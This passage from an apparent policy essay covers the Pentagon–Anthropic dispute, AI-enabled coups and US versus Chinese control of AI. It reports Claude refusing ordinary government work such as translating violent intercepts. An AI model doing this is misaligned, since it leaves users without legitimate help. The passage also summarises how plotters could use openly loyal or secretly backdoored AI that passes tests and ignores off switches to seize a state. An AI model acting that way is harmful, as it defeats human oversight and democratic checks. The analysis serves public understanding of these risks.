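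The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The institute supported the government in the Washington case, but the practical worry is reasonable. According to a declaration by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer might not have time to call during a missile attack.

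Claude had also refused some ordinary government work. PJ Media, which sympathizes with the department, gives as examples threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Refusing to translate a terrorist's message because it is violent doesn't protect anyone. Anthropic later built Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies, to handle more of this work.

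Anthropic's defenders can reply that refusing to sell something on certain terms is different from controlling the buyer. The department was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. He also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. If the government can punish a company for declining a contract, it is hard to see what would stop the government from getting any AI service it wants on any terms.

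Congress could settle the dispute better than either side. If it banned the domestic surveillance that worries Anthropic, "all lawful uses" would no longer include it, and voters could replace the people who set the limit. Until Congress acts, the choice is between an unelected company executive's rules and whatever the administration's lawyers consider legal.

### How AI could help someone seize a democracy

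The second part of the stewardship premise is that the country would remain a democracy. A coup would threaten that more than a contract dispute does. In their 2025 study *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Like the dictator Aschenbrenner imagines, the plotters could use AI in place of people who might refuse to help or might reveal the plot.

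| What the plotters have | How it could help them | Check they would bypass |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | It replaces soldiers and officials, and obeys the leader even when an order is illegal | People who refuse, resign or warn the public |
| AI with a hidden loyalty | Somebody secretly trains a military system to serve them when the moment comes | Safety tests, purchasing rules and the official chain of command |
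| Exclusive access to the best AI | A few people plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone else can | Rival institutions, such as courts, legislatures and other parts of the military, that could normally resist |

An elected president would be in the best position to use AI that is openly loyal to him, because he already commands the army. He might order military robots to seize ballot boxes in cities that voted against him, which some human soldiers would refuse to do. The head of an AI company, or an engineer with enough access, would be better placed to build a hidden loyalty into the AI, and might do it without the president knowing.

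In the Anthropic case, each side feared a mild version of one of these dangers. The government worried that a supplier could secretly build its own preferences into a model the military depended on. There was little evidence that Anthropic would do this, but the general worry is sound. The military and its cloud suppliers test Claude before using it, with prompts that imitate real work, but a model trained to misbehave only after a secret signal could pass these tests because the testers wouldn't know the signal.

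Anthropic worried about AI that would do whatever officials called lawful. Such AI differs from AI loyal to one man, but the two could become hard to tell apart if the president's own lawyers decided what was lawful. Anthropic's contract would have offered little protection, since the company couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the two limits.

No one has yet taken over a country this way. The robots in the example would have to replace a large part of an army, which today's systems can't do. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the kind of AI that the race is meant to produce.

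### Amodei's list of threats and his remedies

Amodei takes the danger of a takeover at home seriously. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked those he feared might use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party came first, followed by democracies with strong AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. Ranking democracies above other dictatorships makes sense because a government can only misuse AI that it has, and the United States has the most. The ranking also supports Anthropic's case for keeping chips from China, though Anthropic would probably have been left off the list if the only aim were to promote that policy.

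In his June essay on policy, Amodei proposed several legal protections:

- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts, legislators and senior officers instead of blindly following orders. A judge or legal panel might have an "off switch."
- The government should not use fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and the ban should ideally cover the police as well.
- Agencies should no longer be able to get around privacy protections by buying people's data from companies.
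- Anyone facing government action, such as a lawsuit or a regulator's order, should have AI at least as capable as the government is using against them.

The ban on buying data would deal with much of the surveillance dispute, because it would turn one of Anthropic's contract terms into something closer to a law. The off switch is meant to stop the loyal robot army, but it would help only if the robots obeyed the judge's signal, and a hidden loyalty could make them ignore it. The right to equal AI could protect a shopkeeper wrongly accused of fraud by a tax agency. It would also bring AI companies more customers, and the government might refuse to share a classified model.

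Amodei also worries that AI companies could become powerful enough to capture the state, as the East India Company partly did in Britain. He offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one check, but outsiders have no vote in it. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 calls for internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also covers how companies control their AI, so it would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the government uses AI.

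### Why Chinese control would be worse

The best reason to fear Chinese control more than American control is that Americans have ways to stop their government that people in China lack. In 2026 a judge blocked the president's order against Anthropic within a month, reporters described the negotiations as they happened, and voters gave the president's opponents large victories in November. Freedom House gave the United States 84 points out of 100 and China 9 in its 2025 edition. The Chinese leadership has already used its technology to help intern large numbers of people in Xinjiang, and nobody in China could vote it out.

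Democracies have interned people too. In 1942 the United States began sending about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, to camps, and the Supreme Court upheld the policy in 1944. Neither elections nor courts protected these people when they most needed it. But critics were free to argue for an apology and compensation, and in 1988 Congress apologized and paid the survivors. Victims of Xinjiang's camps can't publicly argue for the same at home.

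The best reply is that this advantage is shrinking. The American score was 94 in 2010, and the 2025 edition covers the year before Trump returned to office, so it doesn't reflect his treatment of Anthropic. The appeals court also showed how far judges will defer to the military. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, partly because it didn't want to manage the department's AI supply in "an active military conflict." A war might therefore help a president who wanted fewer limits on military AI.

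Secrecy adds to the problem. Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology, with Elon Musk and the weapons maker Palmer Luckey among its leaders. In November a judge called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public," according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Critics say the panel lets military contractors shape decisions on AI weapons they could profit from. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* notes that Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work. Yet three watchdog groups were able to sue over the panel, and the judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve its messages, whereas Chinese citizens have no similar way to find out who advises their army.

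Chinese control would still be clearly worse than American control for people living under the two governments, at least while American elections and courts keep working. But courts are slow compared with the takeover that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Anthropic's case in Washington was still open nine months after it sued.

People outside the United States have less reason to feel safe. Anthropic's surveillance limit protected Americans, but its terms let the military use Claude to analyze intelligence about everyone else. A Kenyan whose messages an American agency collected couldn't vote against the president or expect much from an American court. She might still prefer American control, because American reporters sometimes expose what their government does abroad. In 2004 they published photographs of soldiers torturing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, months after the abuse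 began.
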